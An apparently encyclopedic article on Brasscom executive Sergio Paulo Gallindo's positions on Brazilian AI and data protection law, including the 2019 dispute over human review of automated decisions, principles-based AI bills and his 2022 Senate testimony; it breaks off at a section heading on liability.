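# Sergio Paulo Gallindo and Brasscom on the regulation of AI in Brazil

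## Gallindo, Brasscom and automated decisions in the data protection law, to 2019

Sergio Paulo Gallindo is a Brazilian engineer and lawyer who was for more than eight years executive president of Brasscom, Brazil's association of information and communication technology and digital technology companies. In that time, he argued the industry's case on both the general data protection law (Law 13,709 of 2018, or LGPD), which Congress wrote during his tenure, and the first bills on artificial intelligence that Congress took up.

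The data protection law already contained a rule that matters for AI. Article 20 covers automated decisions, which are decisions about a person based solely on the automated processing of personal data, such as a bank's software turning down a loan application. In 2018 and 2019 the government and Congress fought over three words in that article, *por pessoa natural* ("by a natural person", meaning a human being).

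### Gallindo's career and Brasscom's members

Gallindo came from telecommunications to succeed Antonio Carlos Rego Gil as CEO of Brasscom. He had been vice-president of Nortel in Brazil and executive director for corporate business at GVT, a Brazilian telephone operator, before becoming general director of British Telecom (BT) in Brazil. He had represented BT at Brasscom since 2009 and joined its board in 2012, according to Ammachchi's *Sergio Paulo Gallindo to Take Over as CEO of Brasscom*. The article is undated but looks ahead to the 2014 World Cup, so he was appointed between 2012 and the middle of 2014.

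Gallindo spoke in 2022 to the commission of jurists, the legal experts whom the Senate had appointed that year to draft an AI law. According to the Senado Federal transcript of 29 April 2022, he introduced himself as an engineer with a master's degree in computer science and a lawyer with a master's in political and economic law. He recalled running several AI experiments at the University of Texas at Austin in the 1990s. He told the jurists that the basic aim of AI is *assertividade* in selection, a term that means something like a hit rate in Brazilian business Portuguese. He had already built his case on article 20 around this idea three years earlier.

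Gallindo was still executive president of Brasscom when he defended Brazil's electronic voting machines before a Senate committee on 14 December 2022 (Gallindo, 2022, *Comissão Senado Futuro para debate sobre a segurança e a transparência*). Affonso Nina, whom Brasscom listed on its board in 2021, later succeeded him and is responsible for the association's positions on the AI bill PL 2338/2023.

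Gallindo spoke for Brasscom's members. Gallindo (2022), in *Comissão de Juristas para o Desenvolvimento e Aplicação da Inteligência Artificial*, counted 87 business groups among them. Of these, 46, a little over half, had Latin American capital, 25 North American, 9 European and 7 Asian, though this count gives a small software house the same weight as Apple, which was also a member. Sixty-two sold technology services, 47 sold software, 20 worked in AI and 15 ran social networks or platforms, with some companies in more than one category. Brasscom had been smaller during the dispute over article 20, with 68 groups in April 2019. Banks, the heaviest users of automated credit decisions, had their own federation, Febraban, which took its own position.

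### Bills, vetoes and the data protection authority

An ordinary bill (*projeto de lei*, or PL) starts in either the Chamber of Deputies or the Senate and then goes to the other chamber for review. If the second chamber changes the bill, the first decides whether to accept the changes. A rapporteur, the member in charge of the bill, writes an opinion on it and may propose a *substitutivo*, a full rewrite that replaces the original text. The president can sign the result or veto all or part of it. Congress can overturn a veto with the votes of at least 257 deputies and 41 senators, as Serpro, the federal government's data-processing company, explained in *Congresso aprecia vetos presidenciais à Lei nº 13.853/2019*.

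A provisional measure is a text issued by the president that has the force of law at once. Congress then has a limited time to make it permanent, amend it or let it lapse. A joint committee of deputies and senators looks at it first. Article 20 came back to Congress this way only months after it had passed.

Brazilian debates over technology often distinguish ex ante from ex post regulation. Ex ante regulation imposes duties that a company must meet before anyone uses its product, such as obtaining a licence or a prior assessment. Ex post regulation means intervention after a problem appears, through liability, consumer law or competition law. In his 2022 slides, Gallindo matched ex ante rules to essential services, specialised professions, natural monopolies and scarce public resources, and ex post rules to markets with many competing suppliers and constant innovation. For example, an ex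 ante rule might require an audit before a bank could use a credit-scoring model on any customer, whereas an ex post rule would let the bank use the model and give customers a remedy when something went wrong. Article 20 is closer to ex post regulation, because it allows automated decisions and requires a review only when the affected person asks for one. However, a company that must offer human review has to employ reviewers, and much of the dispute was about that cost.

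The ANPD, the national data protection authority, interprets the LGPD, writes the detailed rules under it, inspects companies and public bodies, and imposes penalties. Deputy Orlando Silva, rapporteur of the joint committee in 2019, counted more than fifty references to the authority in the law in the committee's opinion, Congresso Nacional's *Parecer (CN) nº 1, de 2019* (2019). The LGPD became law without the authority because President Michel Temer vetoed the articles that set it up, on the ground that the constitution left such a step to the executive. In December 2018 he created it inside the Presidency by Provisional Measure 869.

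Gallindo supported a strong regulator for data protection. In *Lei de Proteção de Dados Pessoais e ANPD*, his slides for the joint committee, Gallindo (2019) called the authority's legal form inadequate. He wanted it to have functional independence, financial autonomy, the power to make rules, and staff who understood both fundamental rights and technology. He also wanted it funded only from the budget, without new taxes or income from fines. In June 2022, Gallindo (2022), in *Dia Nacional de Proteção de Dados no Brasil*, described the change of legal form as still under way, through another provisional measure.

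### What a refused borrower could demand in 2018

The LGPD grew out of three bills that moved through Congress in parallel, with PL 4060/2012 and the government's PL 5276/2016 in the Chamber of Deputies and PLS 330/2013 in the Senate. In April 2019, Gallindo credited the parallel debates with producing a balanced text, and he cited a manifesto in which 80 organisations and individuals had urged the Senate to pass it quickly.

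That text gave people the right to ask for a natural person to review decisions that were based solely on automated processing and affected their interests, expressly including decisions that define a person's personal, professional, consumer or credit profile. A further paragraph required the company to give clear information, on request, about the criteria and procedures behind the decision, subject to trade secrets. Another let the ANPD audit the processing for discrimination if the company withheld that information on grounds of secrecy.

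If a bank's software rejected a woman's loan application, she could ask which criteria had counted against her and insist that a person review the decision. The reviewer could still refuse the loan.

The consumer institute Idec took a somewhat wider view of article 20. In its slides for the 2019 hearing, *Tratamento de dados no setor privado, tratamento automatizado*, it found four rights in the article: to information about the criteria, to object to the automated decision, to human review, and to petition the authority for an audit. The right to object is a matter of interpretation, since the article mentions requesting a review but not refusing automated processing altogether. Idec also described the article more broadly as due process against the mistakes of automated decisions, which fits the text well.

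### The provisional measure and Gallindo's case for it

Provisional Measure 869, of 28 December 2018, left the right to review in place and took out the words "by a natural person". Nazareno and Pinheiro recorded the deletion in a note for the Chamber of Deputies, and Silva drew the consequence in his opinion: computer systems could now carry out the review as well. The two paragraphs on information and audits stayed as they were. Under this version our borrower could still ask for the criteria and still ask for a second look, but the bank could answer by putting her application through software again. (Anyone who checks the wording in Idec's slides should know that the slide headed with the measure's number reproduces the 2018 text, human reviewer included.)

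The joint committee held its hearing on automated decisions on 16 April 2019. The agenda, Congresso Nacional's *Pauta da 5ª Reunião da CMMPV 869/2018* (2019), gave the theme as data processing in the private sector, automated processing and the right to explanation. Gallindo was among the invited speakers.

He supported removing the requirement for human review. He wrote in his slides that algorithms had improved and automated decisions were now right more often than human ones. He argued that dropping the human reviewer therefore gave companies a better balance of costs and benefits, and possibly made them more responsive to requests for review. He added that companies should be encouraged to provide explanations and guidance, so that people could make better-informed use of their rights. Silva, summarizing the hearing, attributed a narrower point to him, that human review could be expensive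 for small and medium-sized companies.

Gallindo told the committee that he had seen no pressing need to improve the LGPD, apart from filling the gap left by the veto of the ANPD, but that the provisional measure had opened "a scenario of opportunities". By his account, then, Brasscom could have accepted human review, but he took the chance to get rid of it when the government offered one.

### The replies

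Idec summed up its answer on its last slide as a choice between letting the algorithms that had made a mistake review it and keeping people's right to a human reviewer. It argued that algorithms are literal and cannot weigh a case consciously. According to the summary in the Congresso Nacional opinion, Idec's representative, Diogo Moyses Rodrigues, also responded to the cost argument by saying that only some decisions would go to a human reviewer and that nobody wanted to create a review industry.

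Idec's point about the erring algorithm shows a weakness in the argument from accuracy, even if machines do decide better, as Gallindo's slide claimed without citing a study. Suppose a scoring model wrongly refuses 5 creditworthy applicants in every 100, and a loan officer would wrongly refuse 10. The model is more accurate overall, but if those five applicants ask for a review and the bank feeds the same data into the same model, the model will refuse all five again. Higher average accuracy is a good reason to let the model decide first, but it is little help in deciding who should review the refusals.

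The opposing view has some merit. Many bad credit decisions come from bad data, and correcting a wrong entry and running the model again may be all the applicant needs. Consumer law already gave her the right to have false information corrected. Human review also doesn't guarantee a better decision. Juliana Abrusio Florêncio, a legal scholar who spoke at the same hearing, denied that algorithms were neutral but thought human review was useless by itself. She thought people needed an explanation, and transparency before that. Her position is close to Gallindo's second point, but he spoke of encouraging companies to explain. The LGPD already required them to disclose their criteria, so encouragement could only matter for explanations that went beyond that.

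Idec also cited an existing law, the positive credit register law, which lets consumers learn the main elements and criteria of a risk analysis and request review of a decision made exclusively by automated means. This helps show that review was not new to Brazilian credit, but it does not help with the disputed words, because the passage Idec quoted does not specify who must carry out the review.

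Among the other speakers, both business groups and the Central Bank raised doubts about requiring human review. Carlos Oliveira, for the European Union's delegation, supported it, as did Marina Pita of the children's rights institute Alana, who argued that higher costs for companies should not decide whether children got adequate protection. Ítalo Nogueira of Assespro, another technology federation, opposed the obligation. Febraban's representative thought a human reviewer was not always necessary and pointed out that banks could still use one. Paula de Leitão of the Central Bank warned that legally requiring people to review practically every automated decision could hurt the financial system, citing fintechs as an example. Marcelo Bechara, for the broadcasters' association Abert, suggested leaving the question to the ANPD.

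### Silva's compromise

Members of the committee had tabled 176 amendments to the measure, several of them to restore the human reviewer. Amendment 5, from deputy Silvio Costa, would instead have ruled out review where the processing rested on a contract, a regulatory requirement or the person's consent. Since a loan is a contract, a lender could well have used the amendment to refuse our borrower any review. Silva rejected the amendment as contrary to the spirit of the law.

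His own first argument, in the opinion of 7 May 2019, was that people who lack judgement or experience would struggle to defend themselves without a human to deal with, and would be open to abuse. He also argued that algorithms of this kind work from samples, with margins of error, and so cannot accurately describe everyone they are applied to, which is a more general form of the point about the five refused applicants. He worried too that Brazil would depart from article 22 of the European data protection regulation and that this would harm its trade. But he did not want to hold back startups and fintechs in advance, so he did not restore the 2018 wording.

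He accepted the measure's version of the main clause and added a third paragraph. As Congress passed it, § 3 required a natural person to carry out the review, under ANPD rules that would take into account the nature and size of the organisation or the volume of its processing. Under such rules, a borrower at a large bank could have expected a human reviewer, but a borrower at a three-person fintech might not have had one.

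§ 3 addressed Gallindo's cost argument as Silva had recorded it, that human review was costly for small companies, by allowing for lighter treatment of those companies. It did not address the argument in Gallindo's slides, where the saving was for companies in general. The slides predate § 3 by three weeks, so we cannot tell from them whether Brasscom would have accepted the compromise.

### The veto and its outcome

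President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed § 3 on 8 July 2019, when he signed the rest of the bill as Law 13,853. In his message to Congress (Presidência da República, 2019), he said the veto had the support of the ministries of Economy and of Science, Technology, Innovations and Communications, the Comptroller General's office and the Central Bank. The law firm Mayer Brown (2019) summarised the reason as harm to the public interest, because human review would make many companies' current business plans unviable. Bolsonaro mentioned startups in particular and predicted damage to credit-risk analysis and the supply of credit.

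These objections resemble the Central Bank's warning in April and, as arguments against § 3, share its flaw of assuming that every automated decision would be open to human review. Under § 3, the ANPD was to adjust the duty of human review to each organisation's size and business, and it had not yet begun drafting the rules.

The veto message named only state bodies, which leaves open whether companies asked for the veto. Someone requested the whole file under the freedom of information law, including any contributions from outside government, but officials first answered that lawyers' professional secrecy covered it, according to the reply published by Achados e Pedidos (2019). Gallindo supported removing the human reviewer in his April slides, but neither those slides nor the opposition of other business groups is evidence that Brasscom requested the July veto.

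Digital-rights groups wanted Congress to overturn Bolsonaro's nine vetoes, as Congresso em Foco's *Propostas sobre proteção de dados pessoais são debatidas no Congresso* reported. Members set § 3 aside for a separate vote on 28 August, according to the voting record in Congresso Nacional's *Veto Parcial nº 24, de 2019* (2019). On 2 October they let the veto stand. Serpro's *Congresso aprecia veto ao artigo 20 da LGPD* explained that another machine could now review an automated decision.

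That left the borrower with the same rights as under the provisional measure. She can ask for a review and for the criteria, and if the bank cites trade secrecy, the ANPD can audit it for discrimination. The bank may have a person review her case but does not have to. All of this happened before the LGPD's rights took effect in 2020, so no one could use the 2018 version, and the predictions about its cost were never tested.

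Article 20 still needed detailed rules. ANPD (2025) treated issuing them as a legal duty and put them, together with artificial intelligence, on its regulatory agenda for 2025 and 2026. In its response to the authority's consultation, after Gallindo's presidency, Brasscom (2025) asked ANPD to first distinguish between complex systems, AI systems and AI models.

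## Support for a law of principles, 2020 to 2021

Article 20 covers only decisions based on personal data, so it does not apply to a system that sorts coffee beans or predicts when a machine will break down. In 2019 Brazil had no general law on artificial intelligence. The first bills to propose one were short and principles-based (*principiológicos*), meaning that they stated aims and general duties and left the detailed obligations to later rules, courts or codes of conduct. Brasscom came to back a law of this kind, though Gallindo also wanted it to provide substantial public funding.

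The association wrote its own AI principles before there was a bill to support. In November 2019, a month after Congress let the veto on human review stand, Brasscom (2019) issued a charter of principles and recommendations for the development and use of AI. In a later version, Brasscom (2020) endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Brazil's government had also accepted those principles. The first principle, inclusion, was that AI systems should benefit society as a whole and help sustainable development. The charter also called for public policies that encourage AI, fit with good business practice and value "self-determination", which here probably means companies' freedom to set their own rules.

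### The Senate debate of July 2021

Deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced PL 21/2020 in the Chamber of Deputies in February 2020. Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo later introduced PL 872/2021, which was meant to bring international ethical guidelines for AI into Brazilian law. Senators tabled 17 amendments to his bill, on subjects including jobs, fake news and civil liability, and decided to hear specialists before going further. Twelve guests had five minutes each to speak on 16 July 2021, according to the transcript, Senado Federal's *81ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2021).

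Fabricio da Mota Alves, who represented the Senate on the national data protection council, spoke just before Gallindo, who had let him take his turn. Alves thought general principles were a good way to open the discussion but not enough to regulate anything. He wanted developers and users of AI to be accountable for their systems, which would require transparency and record-keeping because inspectors cannot check compliance without them. He also wanted a body that could impose penalties, and suggested the ANPD.

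Gallindo began by giving the senators his own definition of AI, as the branch of computer science that seeks to develop systems able to perform tasks like those of human beings. He said such systems start from algorithms and need a lot of computing power and data. This describes machine learning well, but it fits expert systems less well, because they apply rules written by specialists and may need very little data. Gallindo still counted expert systems as AI in his 2022 slides.

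After a brief case for ex post regulation, he offered the Senate an outline for a law. Gallindo (2022), in *Audiência Pública*, the slides he later showed the commission of jurists, divided it into five chapters:

| Chapter | Contents |
|---|---|
| I. Preliminary provisions | Principles and objectives; definitions of AI, its types and the actors involved; AI as a policy of state; international cooperation; limits on government use |
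| II. Liability and good practice | Civil liability and compensation for harm; recognition of good practice and corporate governance |
| III. Adoption and development | AI in digital government; a development fund for universities working with companies; encouragement for development in government strategies and in business |
| IV. Education and training | Money for computing skills in basic education; AI teaching in secondary schools; money for AI courses in higher education |
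| V. AI council | A body to coordinate strategic action on AI |

Chapters III and IV mattered most to Gallindo. He told the senators that the law's main purpose should be to create ways to fund AI adoption and development, and then to find money for training. When a member of the public asked what Brazil needed for responsible and inclusive AI, he replied that the leading countries give technology time to flourish and are quick to invest in it. Brasscom's members stood to gain from such spending because they sold the software and services it would buy.

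Dora Kaufman, a professor at the Catholic University of São Paulo, gave Gallindo some support. She considered a national AI strategy almost useless without funding, and pointed out that Brazil's strategy of April 2021 had none. But Rafael Krug, of the software companies' federation Fenainfo, argued that public policy could create research programmes without regulation. This is a fair objection, since Congress can pay for laboratories and courses through the budget without first defining artificial intelligence. A statute might protect the funding when governments change, but only if it created a fund with a secure source of income, and Gallindo's outline didn't name one.

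Gallindo came closest to answering Alves when the bill's rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, asked what legal structures Congress should consider. Gallindo insisted that there was no precedent for advanced countries regulating technology. He argued that their approach assumed trust in companies, and that companies were already correcting the faults in their algorithms because they valued ethics. He added that the Civil Code already allowed compensation for any harm.

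The claim about precedent was out of date or close to it. The European Commission had proposed an AI regulation three months earlier, as Gomes mentioned in his question, though Kaufman expected the proposal to change a great deal before it became law. The appeal to companies' ethics is weaker, because it leaves out the companies that don't correct their faults. If a job applicant sues because recruitment software wrongly rejected her, and she has to prove that the employer or the developer was at fault, she will need the records that Alves wanted them to keep.

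### Would detailed rules age too quickly?

Igor Luna, of the digital economy association camara-e.net, gave the business side's main reason for keeping the law general. He argued that regulating AI in 2021 was like trying to regulate the internet in the 1970s, when nobody knew what it would become. (Brazil passed its internet law in 2014.) He wanted a "bridge" regulation with general guidelines that Congress could revise. Specialised agencies would write any detailed rules for their own sectors. The civil aviation agency, for example, would deal with AI in aircraft.

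He also cited speech recognition. Early systems, built around the speech of adult Americans, could not recognize British accents or teenage slang. Companies improved them over time, and Luna thought people would still be waiting for today's voice assistants if developers had needed government approval first.

This is a good argument against licensing and against writing technical standards into a statute. It is much weaker against Alves's position, because a duty to keep records or a power to fine does not become obsolete when speech recognition improves. Waldemar Gonçalves Ortunho Júnior, the ANPD's president, had already argued that morning for both an open, principles-based law, so that it would not go out of date, and a regulator or supervisor, because no law could settle every detail in advance.

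Kaufman found PL 872/2021 and PL 21/2020 much alike and objected that both were too vague. She noted that the European proposal ran to 108 pages, while the Chamber's bill had seven and the Senate's had four. She also pointed to specific gaps in PL 872/2021, which did not distinguish between the risks of a film recommendation and a medical one, set no fines and named no inspector. She was just as worried that a hurried law could do more harm than good.

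### The 1.3% figure

Gallindo supported his call for funding by comparing private and public investment in AI in Brazil. Private investment could reach R$115 billion over the next four years, according to the transcript, while public investment came to only 1.3% of the private total.

The R$115 billion figure is almost certainly a slip, either Gallindo's or the stenographer's. Two months earlier, in *Audiência Pública sobre Governo Digital*, Gallindo (2021) had estimated AI investment for 2021 to 2024 at R$11.5 billion, and he used the same estimate in 2022. His 2022 slides also show where the percentage came from. They list public initiatives at R$150.5 million, which is 1.3% of R$11.5 billion but only 0.13% of R$115 billion.

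The R$150.5 million consists of R$140 million over five years through Embrapii, an organisation that co-finances industrial research; R$10 million for applied research centres; and R$0.5 million for a start-up programme. According to the slides, companies and other private partners supply half of each, so the public share is about R$75 million, or 0.65% of the private estimate. The public money also covers five years, while the private estimate covers four.

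The slides also contain an error in the other direction, which understates the money for the research centres. They list R$20 million over ten years, which is what a single centre would receive at R$1 million a year from the São Paulo research foundation and R$1 million a year from companies, but the programme was for up to eight centres. Marcio Migon, coordinator of Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, told the same Senate session that eight centres could receive nearly R$80 million over ten years. Counting all eight and excluding the companies' money brings the public total to about R$110 million over five years, just under 1%.

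The choice of private total makes a bigger difference. The 2022 slides contain a second estimate, of R$49.7 billion for 2022 to 2025, and the R$150.5 million is only 0.3% of it. The later estimate is more than four times the earlier one. Gallindo used a weaker real for it, but that explains a rise of only about 37%.

The comparison also mixes different kinds of spending, because the private total is mostly what companies expect to spend on using AI, whereas the public programmes pay for research and development. According to Gallindo's slides, development accounts for US$2 of every US$10 invested in Brazil. If that share holds for the R$11.5 billion, companies would spend R$2.3 billion on development, and the R$150.5 million in public funding would equal about 6.5% of that amount. Gallindo was probably right that Brazil's public spending was small, but the 1.3% figure is not a reliable measure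 of it.

### What the Chamber passed

Luisa Canziani, the rapporteur for PL 21/2020, presented a substitute text on 28 September 2021. The Chamber passed it the next day by 413 votes to 15, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian “Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence”* (2021). The Workers' Party had tried to delay the vote but withdrew its obstruction, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 29/09/2021* (2021). Congresso em Foco's *Câmara aprova auxílio social para gás de cozinha* reports that Canziani told the deputies she had taken the best of international experience.

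The approved text, published by Câmara dos Deputados (2023), has ten articles. It defines an AI system as a computational process that works towards objectives set by humans, can learn to perceive and interpret its surroundings, and makes predictions, recommendations, classifications or decisions. The definition excludes automation that only follows preset instructions and cannot learn. Brasscom held the same view of automation, according to a draft summary of submissions by Senado Federal (2022).

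The principles vary in strength. The neutrality principle is worded as a recommendation that developers and operators look for and reduce unlawful bias. The transparency principle is firmer and would give people a right to know when they are dealing with a chatbot and who operates the system. If the system posed a relevant risk to fundamental rights, they could also learn the general criteria it used, subject to trade secrets. Another principle would let developers train AI on copyrighted works as long as this did not affect the owner's normal use of them.

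Much of the rest of the bill restrained the government. Public bodies were to write specific rules only when "absolutely necessary", after a public consultation and a study of the rules' likely effects. They had to weigh a system's concrete risks against its benefits and against the risks of similar systems without AI. The existing regulator in each sector would set rights and duties, recognise self-regulatory bodies, and monitor how companies managed risk. In high-risk cases, it could ask for information about safety measures. The bill itself contained no fines or bans.

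Under the bill, future liability rules should make people pay for harm only where they were at fault, unless another law provided otherwise. The bill kept strict liability towards consumers, so a company would have to compensate them even if it was not at fault, but only for its actual part in the harm. Public bodies and companies providing public services would also be liable for damage their agents caused. The refused borrower from the dispute over article 20 could therefore claim against her bank as a consumer without proving fault, though the bank and the supplier of its scoring model might argue over their shares. The rejected job applicant is not a consumer, so she would have to prove fault under the default rule.

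The bill covers most of chapters I and II of Gallindo's outline, but it includes little of the spending he had called the main purpose. It directs governments to encourage investment, research and training but creates no fund or AI council.

### Brasscom's signature and the objections

Brasscom still supported Canziani's substitute. It was one of 15 organisations that signed ABES's *Manifesto Multissetorial em Defesa do Marco Legal para a Inteligência Artificial*, which called for its approval. Gallindo's name is not on the manifesto, but he called the bill commendable in his 2022 slides. The signatories argued that sector rules or further legislation could adapt a law of principles to later advances. They also said Brazil needed no new authority or specific sanctions, because its laws and institutions already protected individual rights and public money was scarce.

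The signatories also declared that Brazilian society was ready for such a law. In July, Gallindo had said the debate still needed to mature considerably, and Luna, whose association also signed, had warned against haste. The change over those ten weeks probably had less to do with new knowledge about AI than with Canziani's text of the bill, which required little of companies and so gave them less reason to wait.

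Data Privacy Brasil, a research association and training school, had already criticised the original bill for having too many principles and too little binding force. It accepted that strict lists of permitted and forbidden practices had also failed in the past, and wanted a mixture of principles and specific rules. In particular, it asked Congress to set minimum contents for the AI impact report, in which developers or operators describe a system's risks and how they will reduce them. The original bill let public authorities request these reports but barely specified what they should contain. Citing experience with the data protection law, the group argued that such a report creates legal uncertainty and is hard to put into practice when the statute doesn't set out a basic procedure for it.

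Canziani's substitute dropped the reports. TozziniFreire noted that, during the vote, deputies rejected an amendment to require them for high-risk AI. They also rejected one on diversity measures in public administration. The objection therefore applies more strongly to the text Brasscom endorsed than to the one Data Privacy Brasil had read. CDR, a coalition of digital rights groups, similarly argued in its submission to the Senate that a set of principles without effective mechanisms was insufficient.

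The manifesto's claim that existing law was enough holds up fairly well for the borrower, who could rely on consumer law and article 20. It is much less convincing for someone police stop because of a false facial recognition match, since the data protection law excludes processing done solely for public security. The Chamber's bill offered that person principles, a possible claim for damages and the possibility that a public body would later write rules.

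The Senate shelved PL 21/2020 together with PL 872/2021 on 10 December 2024, after approving a substitute text for PL 2338/2023, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020* (2024).

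## Testimony to the Senate's commission of jurists, 2022

On 17 February 2022 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up a commission of jurists to draft a substitute for the Chamber's bill, PL 21/2020, and two Senate bills, PL 5051/2019 and PL 872/2021. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), chaired the 18-member commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was rapporteur. The commission heard more than fifty speakers in twelve panels, held an international seminar and received 102 written contributions, according to Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022). On 1 December it unanimously approved a report containing a draft bill of 45 articles.

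Gallindo spoke by video on 29 April, in a panel on the experience of particular sectors. He told the jurists that Brasscom considered PL 21/2020 a good bill but thought they could improve it. Most of his proposals added detail to the five-chapter outline he had given the Senate the year before. This time he supported them with two foreign texts, the European Union's proposed AI regulation and an American executive order of 2019.

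### AI as software, defined by technique

Gallindo wanted the law to state that AI is software. There had already been disputes in Brazil over the double taxation of software and over copyright, and he thought a clear statement would give companies legal certainty on both. He took the idea from the EU proposal, which defined an AI system as software developed with one or more listed techniques.

Labeling AI as software would settle less than Gallindo hoped, because a tax authority would still have to decide whether a factory robot with a vision system is software, a machine or some of each. Bruno Jorge, who spoke on the same panel for the industrial development agency ABDI, said people often think of AI only as software when it also includes robotics. Gallindo's slides also list robotics as "embedded AI".

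He also wanted the law to say which techniques count as AI. He found the OECD's definition, which describes what AI systems do, too ethereal. The EU proposal added an annex of techniques in three groups: machine learning; methods based on logic and knowledge, including expert systems; and statistical, search and optimisation methods. Gallindo said he had always thought laws should stay out of technological detail. He said such a list was not good drafting, but that AI seemed to need an exception. He suggested safeguards, which he did not specify, so that the list would not hold back new kinds of AI.

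This is hard to reconcile with the case for a law of principles, which rested on the fear that technical detail would go out of date. Another problem is that the list in his slides mixes techniques such as deep learning and Bayesian networks with uses such as facial recognition, autonomous vehicles and diagnosis from medical images. It also includes expert systems, although Brasscom wanted the definition to exclude automation that only follows fixed rules.

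### Existing regulators and an advisory council

Gallindo proposed regulating AI through the agencies Brazil already had. The constitution reserves legislation on computing to the federal level, so in his view the country already had the centralisation that the EU needed a regulation to achieve. This constitutional rule does not, however, determine who enforces the law. The agencies had specialised staff, and his main example was the health regulator, Anvisa, which he considered far better placed than any other public body to assess AI in health. The American order had likewise relied on existing agencies instead of creating one for AI.

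Anvisa is a good example because it already regulates the products that medical AI goes into. It is harder to say which agency would handle the case of a job applicant whom recruitment software wrongly rejected. Article 20 gives the ANPD only a narrow power to audit that software. Like Gallindo, Black and Murray (2019) argued in *Regulating AI and Machine Learning* that existing regulators should quickly write rules for AI in their own fields. But they saw little evidence that regulators had the capacity to evaluate every use, and warned of a patchwork with overlaps and gaps.

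Thiago Sombra, one of the moderators, asked Gallindo whether he already saw conflicts between sector rules that the commission should address. Gallindo said no, but called his answer provisional because Brasscom had not studied the matter. Crisleine Yamaji of the banking federation Febraban had just described two such problems. She feared that several authorities would punish a company for the same act, and that banks would have to meet obligations that did not apply to new, unregulated competitors in financial services.

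Other companies were more open to a central body. Gustavo Xavier de Camargo spoke that morning for P&D Brasil, an association of Brazilian technology manufacturers. According to the Senado Federal's *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), he wanted the law itself to settle the question of a central regulator, which could set basic rules and coordinate the sector agencies.

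Gallindo proposed an advisory council to meet the need for coordination. It would be modelled on the Internet Steering Committee, which brings together government, business, academia and civil society. The council would monitor and promote AI, issue opinions and coordinate strategic projects across the ministries. He argued that this arrangement was feasible for Brazil. But an advisory council could not settle a dispute between two agencies or help the job applicant.

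The jurists' draft would keep the sector regulators and have the government designate a central authority to issue general rules, run a permanent forum with the sector agencies and impose penalties, including fines of up to R$50 million per infringement. Its chapter on supervision does not provide for an advisory council.

### Do advanced countries regulate late?

Gallindo began his argument on risk with the EU proposal, which sorts AI systems by their potential to cause harm and names some activities as high-risk. His slides mention biometric identification, critical infrastructure, policing and support for judges. He accepted that these activities were serious and that listing them was reasonable. He objected to rigid categories of high and low risk because the level of risk would depend on how the technologies developed. He then said that advanced countries legislate late to encourage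 innovation. He concluded that regulation was possible and necessary but should be "surgical" and, as far as possible, ex post, once technologies had matured.

His objection to rigid categories is reasonable, but it supports a revisable list more than it supports waiting. The jurists' draft included such a list. It named 14 high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, and the authority could add others based on criteria such as the number of people affected and how hard the harm would be to reverse. Before changing the list, the authority would have to consult the public and the sector regulator and study the likely effects.

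The weakest step in Gallindo's argument is his claim that advanced countries were deliberately holding back from regulating AI to help innovators. The EU proposal counts against this, as it does against his 2021 claim that there was no precedent for regulation. It contained outright bans and duties that companies had to meet before selling a system. Because it was still only a proposal, Gallindo could fairly have said that most advanced countries had not yet legislated on AI, as João Paulo Cândia Veiga, a professor at the University of São Paulo, told the commission. But the lack of legislation doesn't show that these countries were holding back on purpose, and the Europeans plainly were not.

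Earlier technologies don't follow a single pattern. Black and Murray compared the telephone with radio. Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, and the United States did not regulate the market until 1910. Guglielmo Marconi demonstrated radio in 1896, and by 1906 there had been an international conference on regulating it, because the airwaves were scarce and had to be shared. In his slides, Gallindo also put scarce public resources under ex ante regulation. But Black and Murray found that safety has since become the main reason for requiring approval in advance, as with medicines and self-driving cars. They also treated the internet as a warning against waiting to regulate. From about 1995 to 2010, governments dealt with harms one at a time, and by the end a few large platforms were setting the rules through their contracts with users.

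### The exchange with Estela Aranha

Estela Aranha, a member of the commission, told Gallindo that he had called for ex post regulation without developing the point, and asked to understand it better. She then set out a series of cases from the work of Julia Black, a professor of law at the London School of Economics. The cases depend on whether the harm falls on individuals or on a whole system, and on whether money can make it good. Aranha's version follows the one in Black and Murray closely:

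| Kind of harm | Usual regulation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, and money can compensate for it | Liability after the harm | Claims for negligence or defective products |
| Individual, but serious enough to call for prevention | Specific authorisation beforehand | Financial services |
| Individual, and beyond compensation, such as a threat to life | Licensing, continuous monitoring and stricter standards of consent | Medicines |
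| Systemic, but money can compensate for it | Rules beforehand as well as remedies afterwards | Payment systems |
| Systemic, and beyond compensation | Strict control of both development and use, with extensive testing | Nuclear power, aviation |

Individual consent does not work in the systemic cases, because one person cannot accept a risk on behalf of everyone else. Aranha put AI in public security in this last group and said a ban was sometimes the right answer there. AI is a general technology with an enormous variety of risks, so she asked how anyone could choose one form of regulation in advance. She expected Brazil to need all the forms.

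Gallindo replied that everything she had said fitted what he had been trying to explain. He compared hydroelectric with nuclear power. Both produce energy, but their risks and the treatment they need are completely different. AI would be present in both kinds of power station, so he saw no sense in choosing either ex ante or ex post regulation for the technology as a whole. He thought the choice should depend on how the technology was used. Aranha thought they agreed, because the point was to regulate the uses of AI and not the technology.

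Gallindo had treated ex post regulation as the default in his presentation, but in his reply a few minutes later he dropped that default. His slides had left room for this change by listing systemic risk among the reasons for acting ex ante. Black and Murray also use nuclear power as an example of the strictest class, so he was accepting heavy controls for at least some AI. His hydroelectric example works less well, because a dam also needs licences before anyone builds it. His two power stations therefore illustrate heavier and lighter ex ante regulation, not ex post regulation.

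They did not settle who would classify the uses or what would happen to a use that nobody had classified yet. If a bank's software turns down a borrower, her loss is individual and a court could put a figure on it, which points to liability after the event. But if most banks buy their scores from the same supplier, one fault can shut thousands of people out of credit at once, and the harm begins to look systemic. The jurists put credit scoring on the high-risk list. Gallindo could have disagreed with that decision without contradicting what he had told Aranha.

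The agreement also weakens his objection to fixed categories. If duties depend on how a product is used, a company needs to know before launch which category its product belongs to, so somebody has to classify uses in advance. He can still argue that the classification should be easy to change.

### Who pays when AI causes harm

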